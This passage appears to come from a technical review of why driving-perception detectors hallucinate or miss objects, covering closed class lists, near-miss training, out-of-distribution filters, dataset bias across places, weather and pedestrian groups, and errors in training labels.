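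*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that importance weights influenced a deep network early in training but had less and less effect as training continued, provided the network could separate the classes in its training data. This makes sense, because the weights multiply the loss, and little loss remains once the network gets every training example right with high confidence. Penalising large parameter values restored some of the effect, but Byrd and Lipton point out that nobody would know how large a penalty to choose. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same fading on small photographs. Engineers can also change how often training draws each kind of example, as in the coverage-aware sampling used for world models.

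### A list without "none of these"

If an object is missing from the training data, it is often missing from the model's list of possible outputs too. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes a detector trained on ten classes as "structurally incapable" of reporting an eleventh.

Softmax makes this worse by forcing the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a classifier has only the classes "car" and "truck", and a picture of a camel gets raw scores of 3 and 1. Softmax turns these into 88% and 12%. The 88% measures only how much more the camel resembles the training cars than the training trucks, not how closely it resembles either.

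Training does not require such a network to learn what distinguishes a camel from both. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs. The network's internal representations of the dogs largely overlapped with those of the cats. It could have learned to tell the two apart, but its task did not require it. A standard method for flagging unfamiliar images scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

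Most of any image is road, wall or sky, so detectors can output nothing for a region. Many have a background class for this, which engineers train on regions without a labelled object. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) points out that these regions include objects that nobody labelled. In *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (2020), Dhamija, Günther and colleagues argue that a background class cannot be enough, because there are infinitely many things outside the detector's classes and a dataset can sample only a few. They tested detectors trained on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs that has no elephant class. One detector labelled an elephant a cow with a confidence score of 0.96.

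Other detectors, including early versions of the widely used YOLO models, estimate an objectness score before they assign a class. YOLO's designers intended this score to be the probability that a region holds one of the known classes. Dhamija and colleagues found that it was also high for many unknown objects, so it works more like a test for objects in general. A likely reason is that cows and cars differ from grass and road largely by having a closed outline and contrasting with their surroundings, and a camel does too. The class score is then higher for "cow" than for "bus" because the camel has four legs. If a detector multiplies an objectness of 0.9 by a class score of 0.9, it labels the camel a cow with a confidence of 0.81.

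### Does a longer list help?

Newer open-vocabulary detectors learn from huge collections of captioned web images and let the user type in the class names. They still have the same problem because the user supplies a finite list, even though hardly any object is missing from their training data. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) gave seven such detectors lists that left out every labelled class in the picture, so every box was an error. The detectors produced between 20 and 300 boxes per image. The lack of a minimum score inflated that count, but the scores also did not separate correct boxes from wrong ones. At a threshold that kept 95% of correct detections, at best about one box in five was correct. Adding more and more class names made performance worse.

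*The Cost of Omission* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that giving an object detector extra names as context can reduce labelling errors. The researchers asked Grounding DINO-L to find eight classes at a time. Out of every 100 objects that belonged to none of those classes, the detector labelled 52 as one of the eight. In one image, it labelled a vase as a bowl. The researchers then had a separate image model suggest names for the things in each scene, and gave those names to the detector as context without letting it use them as answers. The errors fell from 52 to about 10 per 100, and in a second detector from 58 to 24. Names of objects that were in the picture helped much more than names of absent ones.

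The detector's training was the same in both runs. It had evidently learned enough to tell a vase from a bowl, but the short list kept it from using what it had learned. More pictures of vases would therefore be unlikely to fix this kind of error.

A different design scores whether something is present separately from where it is. *SAM 3* (2025), a model that outlines whatever object a user names, computes one score for whether the named thing is anywhere in the image and multiplies it by the score of each candidate object. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) tests this design on seven tasks that go beyond ordinary object categories. SAM 3 correctly returned nothing for 99.6% of absent concepts, but it responded to only 35.9% of present ones. With the presence score fixed at one, so that it had no effect, the model responded to 90.5% of present concepts but rejected only 22.4% of absent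 ones. After retraining on the tasks, the whole model responded to 98.2% of present concepts and rejected 86.7% of absent ones. The design let the model answer "none", but the model needed suitable training to do so at the right times.

### Confidence far from the data

One explanation for overconfidence is the structure of the network. Many image networks are built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network of such units divides its possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function within each. As an input is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually stays within one region, where each class score changes linearly with α. If the score for "car" grows as 2α and the score for "truck" as α, the gap between them is α. Softmax then gives "car" a confidence of 73% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 5, approaching 100% as α grows.

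Hein and colleagues proved that this overconfidence occurs in almost every direction away from the training data, under a condition that nearly any normally trained network meets. They also proved that in another type of network, whose scores depend on the distance to stored training examples, the scores fade to zero far from the data and confidence falls towards an even split, such as 10% each for ten classes. Overconfidence far from the data is therefore a property of some architectures, not of learning from examples in general.

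The theorem is at most suggestive for cameras. Pixel values have a maximum, so no image can be arbitrarily far from the training data, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not directly apply to images. To reduce overconfidence, they filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalised confidence on them. This lowered the model's confidence on noise and unrelated photographs, with similar accuracy on the original task.

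### Training on near misses

Wu and colleagues applied the same idea to object detectors, using real pictures instead of noise. They tested three detectors with different designs: YOLOv10, which finds and classifies objects in one pass; Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them; and RT-DETR, which uses a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. The versions they tested were trained on BDD-100K, a large set of American driving scenes, and on PASCAL VOC.

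Their method relies on near misses, which are objects that resemble a training class in appearance or meaning but do not belong to any training class. Similar classes, such as cat and dog, can share the same near misses. A language model suggested candidate categories. The researchers then took about 2,000 pictures from Caltech 256, a general image collection, and used another detector to discard any that contained an object from a training class.

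They trained each detector for 20 more rounds on its original data plus these pictures, and counted everything in the new pictures as background. This lowers the objectness of things that merely look like a car or a cow. For Faster R-CNN, they also weighted errors on near misses ten times as heavily as ordinary errors, and discarded any region whose background score was higher than all its class scores.

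For the test, the researchers gathered 1,000 pictures of objects similar to the known classes and 1,000 of very different objects or empty backgrounds. None of the pictures was supposed to contain a known class, so every box with a score of at least 0.25 counted as a hallucination. They also tried a filter that needs no retraining. It compares the network's internal description of each detected object with those of the most similar familiar objects, and marks the object as unknown if the distance is too large. The percentages in the table combine their counts for the two sets of pictures.

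| Detector and training data | False boxes at first | Cut by the filter alone | Cut by near-miss training alone | Cut by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, BDD-100K | 1,367 | 46% | 84% | 91% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD-100K | 4,210 | 50% | 85% | 91% |
| RT-DETR, BDD-100K | 4,365 | 39% | 68% | 82% |
| YOLOv10, PASCAL VOC | 1,386 | 55% | 67% | 86% |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC | 3,485 | 47% | 48% | 72% |
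| RT-DETR, PASCAL VOC | 3,900 | 32% | 51% | 78% |

The main results, cuts of 82–91% for BDD-100K and 72–86% for PASCAL VOC, therefore come from near-miss training and the filter together. The paper's abstract credits the 91% to the training alone, which overstates the training's effect. The training still had a larger effect than the filter in all six cases, though only slightly larger for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC.

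A small number of training pictures can greatly reduce a specific error. Detectors trained on BDD-100K often labelled horses as pedestrians. Adding 64 horse pictures to the training data as background examples cut the false detections on other horse pictures by more than 60%, and adding 200 cut them by more than 80%. Adding more than 200 made little further difference.

The closeness of the near misses may matter less than the theory suggests. In a separate comparison, Wu and colleagues used the candidate categories closest in meaning to the known classes and then the most distant ones. By the counts they report, the closest cut false boxes by about 85% and the most distant by about 75%. Most of the benefit seems to come from showing the detector a variety of objects it should ignore.

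The retrained YOLO model still labelled a white tiger cub as a cat, a monkey on grass as a bird, and an offshore drilling platform as a boat. The last two errors suggest that the detector relies partly on backgrounds, here grass and sea, that appeared with birds and boats in its training data. Maps of the image regions that most influenced its outputs also suggest this. Before the retraining, many false bird detections came from green foliage; afterwards, the influential regions in ordinary pictures lay more on the objects themselves.

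### The price in missed objects

Near-miss training lowered normal accuracy only slightly. YOLOv10's standard accuracy score on driving scenes fell by about one percentage point, from roughly 26%. Accuracy on small and half-hidden objects hardly changed, but Wu and colleagues note that it was already so low that it had little room to fall.

The extra rule for Faster R-CNN had a larger drawback. On BDD-100K, before any near-miss training, it raised the share of boxes that were correct from 61% to 76% but lowered the share of real objects found from 72% to 64%. Many of the discarded boxes were around small, distant or badly lit objects, which on a road can easily include pedestrians.

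Counting only false boxes is also a problem, because a detector that outputs no boxes would get a perfect score. A car whose software labels a camel as a horse will probably stop, but if near-miss training has taught the software to treat the camel as background, the car may drive into it unless another sensor or module detects an obstacle. *Unknown Sniffer for Object Detection* (Liang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) introduces an objectness score designed partly to avoid suppressing unknown objects in this way.

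*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual scores leave out objects the detector ignores. In one widely used test, a detector trained on BDD-100K put no box on 59% of the pictures, and those pictures had no effect on its score. The paper introduces a corrected test that also counts ignored objects. With the driving detectors, the filters correctly flagged only about 3% to 9% of the unknown objects, and most of the rest got no box. Unknown objects that resembled a known class were easier to find, but the detectors also mislabeled them more often.

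How many false boxes to accept depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives a rule for this. If a miss is λ times as harmful as a false alarm, the software should keep every box whose probability of being real is at least 1 / (1 + λ). With λ = 9, it should keep every box with a probability of at least 10%. The rule applies only to boxes that the detector produces, and in that paper's driving data between 11% and 18% of objects got no box at any threshold.

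Adding background images to the training data can reduce misses as well as false alarms. *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector for barriers and other roadwork signs. Extra background images cut its false alarms by over 80% and its misses by 25%. Raising its confidence thresholds then almost eliminated the remaining false alarms, but the detection rate for barriers fell from about 90% to 75%. The background images seem to have made the detector better at telling roadwork signs from their surroundings, whereas the higher thresholds only made it discard more detections.

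### Filters added after training

A filter like the one in the table works on a detector that has already been trained, and it added only about 0.3 milliseconds in tests by Wu and colleagues. Unlike near-miss training, the filter marks the camel as unknown instead of removing it from the output, so a planner can still avoid the animal.

Li and colleagues doubt that filters can reliably detect unfamiliar images. Many filters measure how uncertain the network is about which class to choose, not whether the image is unfamiliar. A classifier may split its score between "cat" and "sofa" for a photograph of a cat on a sofa, even though both are familiar, while giving an unfamiliar camel a 99% score as a cow. In tests on 14 image classifiers, such filters let through more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Filters based on distance, including the one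 in the table, rely on features that the network learned for another purpose. Even when Li and colleagues trained a classifier directly on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real filter has, it could not fully separate the two.

They also criticise training on unfamiliar examples. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In another experiment, training a classifier to be uncertain about unfamiliar images cut its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones by over 10%. Training a car's perception model to be uncertain about unfamiliar objects such as camels could likewise make it worse at recognising cyclists in the rain.

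These results are hard to reconcile with the large cuts that Wu and colleagues achieved on objects unlike their near misses. However, the two groups measured different things. A detector can produce fewer false boxes by becoming more cautious, without getting better at telling familiar objects from unfamiliar ones. Detectors also start with a background class and plenty of varied background, which the keyboard-and-porcupine network lacked. Near-miss training probably works better for detectors than the small experiment implies, but it will likely help less on the road than a 91% cut suggests.

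Flaws in the older tests also make the filters look worse than they are. Up to 13% of the objects detected in the test pictures turned out to be familiar, and these came from just 104 of 1,852 images. According to Wu and colleagues, they raised the share of unfamiliar objects that seemed to get past a filter by about 10 percentage points for PASCAL VOC and 6 for BDD-100K. Wu and colleagues also found that about 17% of the BDD-100K images used to set a filter's threshold contained objects outside the list, such as animals, which makes the threshold too lenient. These figures are estimates, because another detector checked the images. But Montoya and colleagues independently found people and dining tables in test sets that were supposed to contain neither.

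### Data, objective, architecture or sensor?

The strongest argument against blaming the data is that the training objective is at fault. If a network only has to choose among known classes, more examples of those classes will not teach it to recognise anything else. Li and colleagues argue that even unlimited data on familiar classes, which would eliminate the network's uncertainty about its own parameters, would not prevent it from encountering unfamiliar objects such as camels. Adding pictures of camels would help only if the network were also trained to treat them as background or label them "unknown".

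Architecture also matters. The three detectors trained on BDD-100K produced between 1,367 and 4,365 false boxes on the same test pictures. Their training data are unlikely to explain this threefold difference. Some of the difference may come from using the same threshold of 0.25 for all three, because a score of 0.3 can mean different things in YOLOv10 and RT-DETR. Near-miss training reduced the false boxes of all three without changing their architecture, which is good evidence that gaps in the data also contributed.

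Sensor limits are harder to measure from these experiments. A pedestrian who occupies six pixels may be indistinguishable from a signpost, whatever the training data. An ideal network would then fall back on its prior, which depends on how often each object appeared in training. More pictures of distant pedestrians could make the network's confidence more accurate, but the car would need a sharper camera, a second sensor or a closer view to tell the pedestrian from the signpost.

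## How do unrepresentative samples make perception worse for some places, conditions and people?

Bias usually enters a driving dataset for practical reasons. Cars that record data need drivers, a garage and a permit, so companies tend to film near their own offices. Crews work mostly by day and may stay in during a snowstorm. A fleet often consists of one model of car with the same sensors in the same positions. Labelling is expensive, so companies keep only some recordings and may discard those in which rain has smeared the lens. The resulting covariate shift affects some streets, seasons and people more than others.

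The way videos are filmed can also bias a dataset. Anti-UAV300 is a collection of videos for training systems that spot drones. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* that its drones cluster in the middle of the picture because an operator kept turning the camera towards them. All the videos also show clear weather.

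Public driving datasets have similar limits. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe the first five datasets below in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, and Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) describe BDD-100K in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*.

| Dataset | Where the cars drove | Night | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Around Karlsruhe, Germany | No | No |
| Lyft Level 5 | Around Palo Alto, California | No | No |
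| Argoverse | Miami and Pittsburgh | Yes | No |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | Yes | Yes |
| Waymo | Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco | Yes | Yes |
| BDD-100K | New York, San Francisco, Berkeley and the area near San Jose | Yes | Yes |

A dataset can include a condition but have very few images of it. In *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (2023), Li, Sarro and colleagues sorted street images from BDD-100K and two European collections by weather and counted 277 rainy images, 3,800 dry ones, and hardly any with fog or snow. One of the European collections, EuroCity Persons, has unusually broad coverage, with images from 31 cities in 12 countries. But only 4,000 of its 47,300 images are night-time training images, according to George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*.

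### German cars on American roads

Wang and colleagues trained a lidar-based car detector on each of the first five datasets and tested it on all five. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises with both the share of cars found and the share of detections that are correct. On unobstructed cars within 30 metres in Waymo's data, the detector scored 85.3 when trained on Waymo's recordings and 11.9 when trained on KITTI.

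The main cause was the difference in car size. Lidar only reaches the sides of a car that face it, so the detector has to infer the rest of the bounding box from the cars in its training data. At the time, Germany's best-selling car was the Volkswagen Golf, about 4 metres long, while the best-selling vehicle in the United States was Ford's F-Series pickup, about 5 metres long. A detector trained around Karlsruhe therefore tends to draw boxes that are too small for American cars.

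A box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was more than 70%, measured as the volume they share divided by the total volume they cover. Suppose a box lies inside the true one but is 12% too small in length, width and height. The overlap is 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 = 68%, so the box counts as an error even though the detector found the car. Seen from above, where height doesn't matter, the overlap is 77% and the same box passes. This fits the KITTI-trained detector's much better score of 45.2 when Wang and colleagues judged its boxes from above.

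The researchers checked the explanation in two ways. When they lowered the required overlap to below 40% on KITTI's images, detectors trained elsewhere did about as well as the one trained on KITTI, so they were finding the cars. The researchers also took each car that the KITTI-trained detector found in Waymo's data and replaced its predicted dimensions with the true ones, leaving its position and direction unchanged. This raised the score from 11.9 to 77.1.

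A company could not do that on the road, because it doesn't know the true size of each car. But it can find out the average size, for instance from sales figures. Wang and colleagues enlarged every labelled car in the German scenes by the average difference in length, width and height, and stretched the laser points inside each box to match. They then trained the detector further on the altered scenes. The table compares this with other corrections.

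| Correction to the KITTI-trained detector | Score on Waymo's data |
|---|---|
| None | 11.9 |
| Add the average size difference to each output box | 16.2 |
| Train further on German scenes with enlarged cars | 53.3 |
| Train further on ten labelled Waymo scenes | 70.9 |
| Give each detected car its true size | 77.1 |
| *For comparison: train on Waymo's data instead* | *85.3* |

Directly enlarging the output boxes barely helped. The boxes had already grown a little in response to the larger cars, so enlarging them further could make them too big. Using ten labelled scenes from the new place helped more than using average car sizes, probably because the scenes also reflected the sensors, roads and variation among cars there.

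National taste in cars probably isn't the whole explanation. The same KITTI-trained detector scored 51.8 on Lyft's data from Palo Alto. Waymo recorded some of its data in neighboring Mountain View, where drivers presumably buy similar cars. Waymo's dataset has the largest boxes of the five, and part of the difference could come from how annotators drew them, although Wang and colleagues found that most boxes fitted tightly around the laser points. Lyft and Waymo also used different sensors.

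A box of the wrong size is less serious than a missed car, but a planner still needs an accurate position for the end of a truck. Cummings's disputed account of the Cruise bus collision describes the same kind of error with a longer vehicle.

### The same street from a different car

Moving the sensors can make perception worse even if the streets stay the same. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) finds that different lidar layouts produce different patterns of laser points within a single region, and that a detector tuned to one layout often does much worse with another.

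Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) used a driving simulator to isolate the effect of camera position in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, comparing the camera set-up of a small car with that of an SUV. Detectors trained with one set-up were significantly less accurate with the other, and the size of the drop depended on their architecture. Adapting the existing data to the new camera positions removed much of the loss for every detector they tested. A company that switches to a taller car may therefore not have to collect all its training data again.

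A poor sensor seems to do more harm in use than in training. The lidar used to record nuScenes has only 32 beams and returns few points from distant cars. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a detector trained on nuScenes scored 73.4 for bird's-eye-view detection on nuScenes itself but 89.0 on Lyft's data, which came from denser lidar. The detector had evidently learned enough from the sparse data to find cars when given denser data.

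Transfer between datasets is still an unsolved problem. *MAGneT-3D* (2026) introduces a test that trains camera-based detectors on one of four datasets (nuScenes, Waymo, Lyft and ONCE) and evaluates them on the other three. Its maps show that the positions of objects around the recording car differ significantly between datasets. The datasets also divide objects into different classes, so part of the gap between them comes from different definitions.

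### Night, fog and snow

Bad weather can make a scene look unlike anything in the training data, and it can also remove information from the sensor readings. More training data helps only with the first problem. Researchers can separate the two by comparing models that differ only in their training data, a comparison the accident reports lacked. If the model trained on bad weather performs better, the improvement is due to the data. The remaining drop in performance in bad weather is probably due to lost information, although even more training data might still reduce it.

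In a study of drones in fog, Levy Birkental and colleagues trained one detector on clear images and an otherwise identical one on a mixture of clear and foggy images, then tested both at ten levels of simulated fog. On a scale from 0 to 1, the clear-trained detector's score fell from roughly 0.57 in clear air to 0.02 in the thickest fog, a drop of 96%. The score of the detector trained on both fell from 0.515 to 0.093.

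In the thickest fog, the detector trained on clear conditions lost about 0.54 points, and training on fog recovered only about 0.07 of that. At the fog level where this training helped most, it recovered 0.32 points. The clear-trained detector cannot have lost more than about 0.54 points at that level, so missing training data must account for over half of the loss. The errors were mainly missed drones and low confidence scores, not detections of drones that weren't there.

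The simulated fog differed from real fog. It was densest in the middle of the picture, where the drones usually were, regardless of their distance. It also simply faded the scene towards a uniform grey, whereas a real camera adds noise, which could hide a faint drone completely and leave less for training to recover.

Tests on real images gave a similarly mixed result for darkness. George and colleagues took two pedestrian detectors trained on daytime images from the EuroCity Persons dataset and trained them further on its 4,000 night images. The share of pedestrians missed at night fell from 20% to 14% for one detector and from 19% to 16% for the other, averaged over settings that allowed between one false box per hundred images and one per image. The lack of night images therefore explains only part of the errors. Darkness does not explain all the rest, because detectors also miss people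 by day.

Comparing detectors on the same images can also show whether the images contained enough information to detect people. In the rainy images that Li and colleagues collected, the general-purpose Faster R-CNN missed 4.9% of adults, barely more than the 4.4% it missed in dry weather. ALFNet, a detector designed for pedestrians, missed 45% in the rain and 25% in dry weather, so most of the adults it missed in the rain must have been visible. ALFNet may have done worse because its training data contained less rain, but the two detectors also differ in design.

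Sometimes the sensor gets no usable signal. In a bad-weather dataset of 35,000 frames, *DinoRADE* (2026) estimates that rain, fog, sleet or snow completely covered the camera's view in 4,900 and heavily obscured it in another 4,800. In other cases the signal reaches the sensor, but the sensor's software discards it. A lidar unit normally reports only a few peaks in the returning light. In dense fog this discards most of the light returned by objects, according to *Fog-FWL* (2026). The paper provides recordings of the full signal in artificial fog so that researchers can try to recover what is lost.

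Snow is the hardest condition to study this way, because snowy datasets tend to come from different places than clear ones. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) reports that a car detector trained on KITTI scored 6.8 on snowy recordings from Canada. A detector trained on both KITTI and Canadian snow scored 32.6, and one trained on Canadian snow alone scored 47.9. These differences may not be due to snow alone, because the country and the lidar also changed, and KITTI-trained detectors also did badly on Waymo's data from California and Arizona.

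In *How Hard is Snow?*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison by matching 74 snowy drives in the Waterloo region of Canada with clear-weather drives from the same season, using the same vehicle platform on similar roads. In their preliminary results, snow impaired perception both by adding noise that obscured the sensor signal and by creating a kind of scene that the training data lacked.

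Even carefully paired images can differ in more than the condition being tested. *ACDC* (2021) describes a dataset with images of the same places in normal conditions and in fog, rain, snow or darkness. The camera was in front of the windscreen in normal conditions and at night, but behind it in fog, rain and snow. If a detector does worse on the rain images, the windscreen may be partly responsible.

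Yang and Bos (2026) found in *Beyond the Snowflakes* that lidar detection of cars improved as snowfall became heavier in two datasets. Falling flakes added noise, but the cars also returned many more laser points. Yang and Bos suggest that snow lying on a car enlarges its surface and scatters light back to the sensor, whereas bare paint would reflect much of it away. A tester who didn't count the points on each car might have concluded that the detector was robust to snow.

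### Children, skin tone and posture

Unrepresentative samples can also make a detector worse for some groups of people. Li and colleagues tested eight existing detectors, four for general objects and four specifically for pedestrians, on 8,311 street images. Two annotators marked people as children or adults and as male or female, leaving out anyone under 50 pixels tall or substantially hidden.

The eight detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults on average, and every detector did worse on children. The gap between children and adults grew from 22.5 percentage points by day to 25.5 at night. Miss rates did not differ significantly between men and women overall. Only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label were children, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

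An early version of *Bias Behind the Wheel*, published under a different title, reported that the detectors missed darker-skinned people 7.52 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people. In the latest version, the gap is 0.44 points and not statistically significant.

The early 7.52-point figure came almost entirely from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which had gaps of about 30 points each. The other six had an average gap of about 0.2 points. YOLOX and RetinaNet also had the same miss rate for darker-skinned people, 38.78%, which suggests a processing error. In the later version, YOLOX missed slightly fewer darker-skinned than lighter-skinned people in dry weather. The early figure should therefore no longer count as evidence of a skin-tone gap.

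In 2019, Wilson and colleagues sorted people in BDD-100K into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to predict how easily skin burns in the sun. When the detector's box had to overlap the true one by 75%, eight detectors had an average precision of 67.1 for the lighter group and 55.9 for the darker group. With a required overlap of 50%, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4.

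So the detectors found both groups about equally often, but placed their boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people. Li and colleagues also required a 50% overlap, so their latest result is more consistent with the 2019 study than it appears from the headline figures. Whether the less accurate boxes matter on the road depends on how precise they must be for the planner to work properly.

The 2019 result is also uncertain because the test included only 100 darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the score for this group could be off by up to 17 points. All eight detectors showed the gap, but they were tested on the same 100 people, so their agreement is weak evidence that the gap would appear in a different sample. The pattern also appeared in the larger training set, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

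In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in European cities. The detectors were more likely to miss people who had their legs together, had straight elbows or stood side-on to the car. The side view is particularly important because people crossing in front of a car usually appear that way. The detectors also missed people more often when their legs were hidden than when their head or upper body was, which is a problem on streets where parked cars block the view of people's legs.

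### Would balanced data remove the gaps?

A group can have a higher miss rate because it is rare in the training data, or because its members are smaller in the image, more often hidden, or harder to see against the background. The three studies differ in how well they rule out these other causes.

| Study | Size in the image | Hidden people | Light and contrast | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
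| Wilson and colleagues: skin tone | Large figures only | Gap remained without them | Gap remained by day and reversed at night, with only 15 darker-skinned people | Tried with weights |
| Li and colleagues: age, gender, skin tone | Minimum height, but no matching of children with adults | Mostly excluded | Tested by day and night and at three levels of contrast | Not tried |
| Khoshkdahan and colleagues: posture | Gaps kept their direction among people over 110 pixels tall | Tested for each joint separately | Not separated | Not tried |

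Size is the main alternative explanation for the detection gap between children and adults. Li and colleagues found that children had smaller bounding boxes than adults, and that missed pedestrians had smaller boxes than detected ones. But they did not compare children with adults of the same height in pixels, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to size. If most of it is, a sharper camera may help more than extra pictures of children.

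They also repeated their test with only 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the adults, and the age gap hardly changed, so the imbalance in the test images did not create it. They used the same detectors throughout, so they did not test whether balanced training data would remove the gap.

Wilson and colleagues had about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people in their training images, so they gave errors on the darker-skinned group more weight during training. With triple weight, the strict score rose from 59.8 to 63.4 for the lighter-skinned group and from 53.5 to 58.3 for the darker-skinned group. The gap narrowed only from 6.3 to 5.1 points, which could be random variation between training runs. A larger and more varied sample might have helped more, because weighting adds no new people to the data.

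Rarity alone does not easily explain the posture results. About three-quarters of the pedestrians in Khoshkdahan and colleagues' tests had straight elbows, yet the detectors missed them more often than pedestrians with bent elbows. Side views were also slightly more common than back views. The detectors learned partly from other datasets, where the proportions may differ, but straight arms are unlikely to be rare in any of them. A person standing side-on with straight arms and legs together has a narrow outline, which may look too much like a post.

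For children, a direct test would be to train two copies of a detector, one with many more pictures of children, and compare how often each misses children and adults of the same height in pixels. None of the three studies did this.

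## What do wrong and missing labels teach a perception model?

More pictures of children would help a detector only if someone had drawn a box around each child and chosen the right class. The labels are the detector's only source of right answers during training, so it learns their mistakes too.

### How people and machines make labels

In the simplest labelling method, a person draws a rectangle around each object in a camera image and picks a class from a list. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had pedestrians relabelled for *From Label Error Detection to Correction*. Drawing one box took about 44 seconds, and checking it thoroughly, with an average of 48 short answers from different people, took another two minutes of labour. For lidar data, annotators fit a three-dimensional box to the laser points on an object, and often fill in a standard size for the sides that the laser didn't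 reach.

Machines can do much of the labeling more cheaply than people. In *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data*, Chadwick and Newman (2019) ran an existing detector on images from a wide-angle camera and a zoom camera mounted close together. They then copied the zoom camera's detections of distant vehicles into the wide-angle images, so that a new detector could be trained with labels for vehicles that were hard to see there.

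In robotics, the label is often a sentence, such as "put the mug on the shelf", attached to a recording of a person steering a robot arm by remote control. According to *MolmoAct2* (2026), the DROID collection has three instructions for 95% of its 75,000 successful recordings, but the MolmoAct2 team still redid the language labels before training on them. For *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), staff check a random subset of each day's recordings, report problems to the operators, and then review the remaining videos one by one.

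Saeeda, Johansson and colleagues interviewed 20 experts about how labelling goes wrong in the car industry for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025). One wanted to spare annotators from reading 140 pages of guidelines. Another described guidelines that required annotators to label "relevant" pedestrians without defining the word. A third had worked with an American list of classes that didn't include trams.

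Several also worried that annotators approve a machine's suggestions without checking them carefully. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, measured this effect by showing only some annotators a suggested class. For kitchen objects, the suggestion raised the average share of answers naming that class by 17 percentage points, but it had no such effect on street scenes from KITTI. Human checking is probably least reliable where classes are hard to tell apart.

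### From a faulty label to a faulty detection

Training treats a pedestrian without a box as background. A single missing box has little effect, but the network learns omissions that follow a pattern. Because its scores approximate probabilities, its score for a certain kind of pedestrian should approach the share that annotators labelled. If annotators label 90% of nearby pedestrians and 40% of distant ones, an ideal network would score them at about 0.9 and 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would miss all the distant pedestrians, even though annotators labelled 40% of them.

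The same arithmetic applies to a box drawn on empty road. If 2% of bridge shadows have a "car" box by accident, the score for such shadows stays near 0.02, too low for the detector to report a car. If an automatic labeller boxes 70% of them, the next detector will learn to report cars that aren't there. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026) reports some boxes in KITTI with no visible object, often where something completely hid the object. The annotator may have known about the car from an earlier frame, but a detector that sees one frame at a time can only learn to link the box to whatever hid the car.

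Wrong class labels and inconsistent labeling rules teach a model to confuse classes. If half the annotators label scooter riders as pedestrians and half as cyclists, the network should assign each class a probability of about 50%, and a small change in the image could switch the predicted class from frame to frame. In the Tempe crash, changes in the predicted class badly disrupted the system's forecast of the pedestrian's path, though nobody has traced those changes to inconsistent annotation.

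A misplaced box teaches the model the wrong position or size for an object. The same error in pixels matters more for smaller objects. Shifting a box sideways by three pixels leaves an overlap (intersection over union) with the original box of 94% if the box is 100 pixels wide, but only 54% if it is 10 pixels wide.

Sensor timing can misplace boxes even when annotators work carefully. A rotating lidar takes about a tenth of a second per scan, and in that time a car at 30 metres per second travels three metres. The dataset gives all boxes in a scan the same time stamp, but the laser may have hit the car earlier or later. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) examined ten sequences from each of three datasets and found boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place. The errors grew with speed and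 lay mostly along the direction of travel. Boxes tended to be too far forward in Argoverse 2 and too far back in MAN TruckScenes. The Argoverse sequences were those with the fastest traffic, so typical errors in that dataset are smaller. Still, a detector trained on such boxes could learn to place every fast vehicle ahead of or behind its true position.

A model trained on machine-made labels learns the errors in them. Chadwick and Newman's automatic labels missed a car directly in front of the camera and marked a road sign as a vehicle. A detector trained on these labels had an average precision of 0.528 when scored against the machine's own labels, but 0.302 when scored against labels that people had made for part of the test set. That subset may have been harder, but the gap suggests that the detector had learned to reproduce the machine's labels more than to find vehicles.

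### Which errors average out?

Chadwick and Newman compared the faults by adding them at random to KITTI's labels and training a new detector each time. The detector trained on the original labels scored 0.629 on cars.

| Fault added to the labels | Probability 25% | Probability 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong classes for all objects in an image | 0.506 | 0.385 |
| Box shifted and resized | 0.577 | 0.502 |
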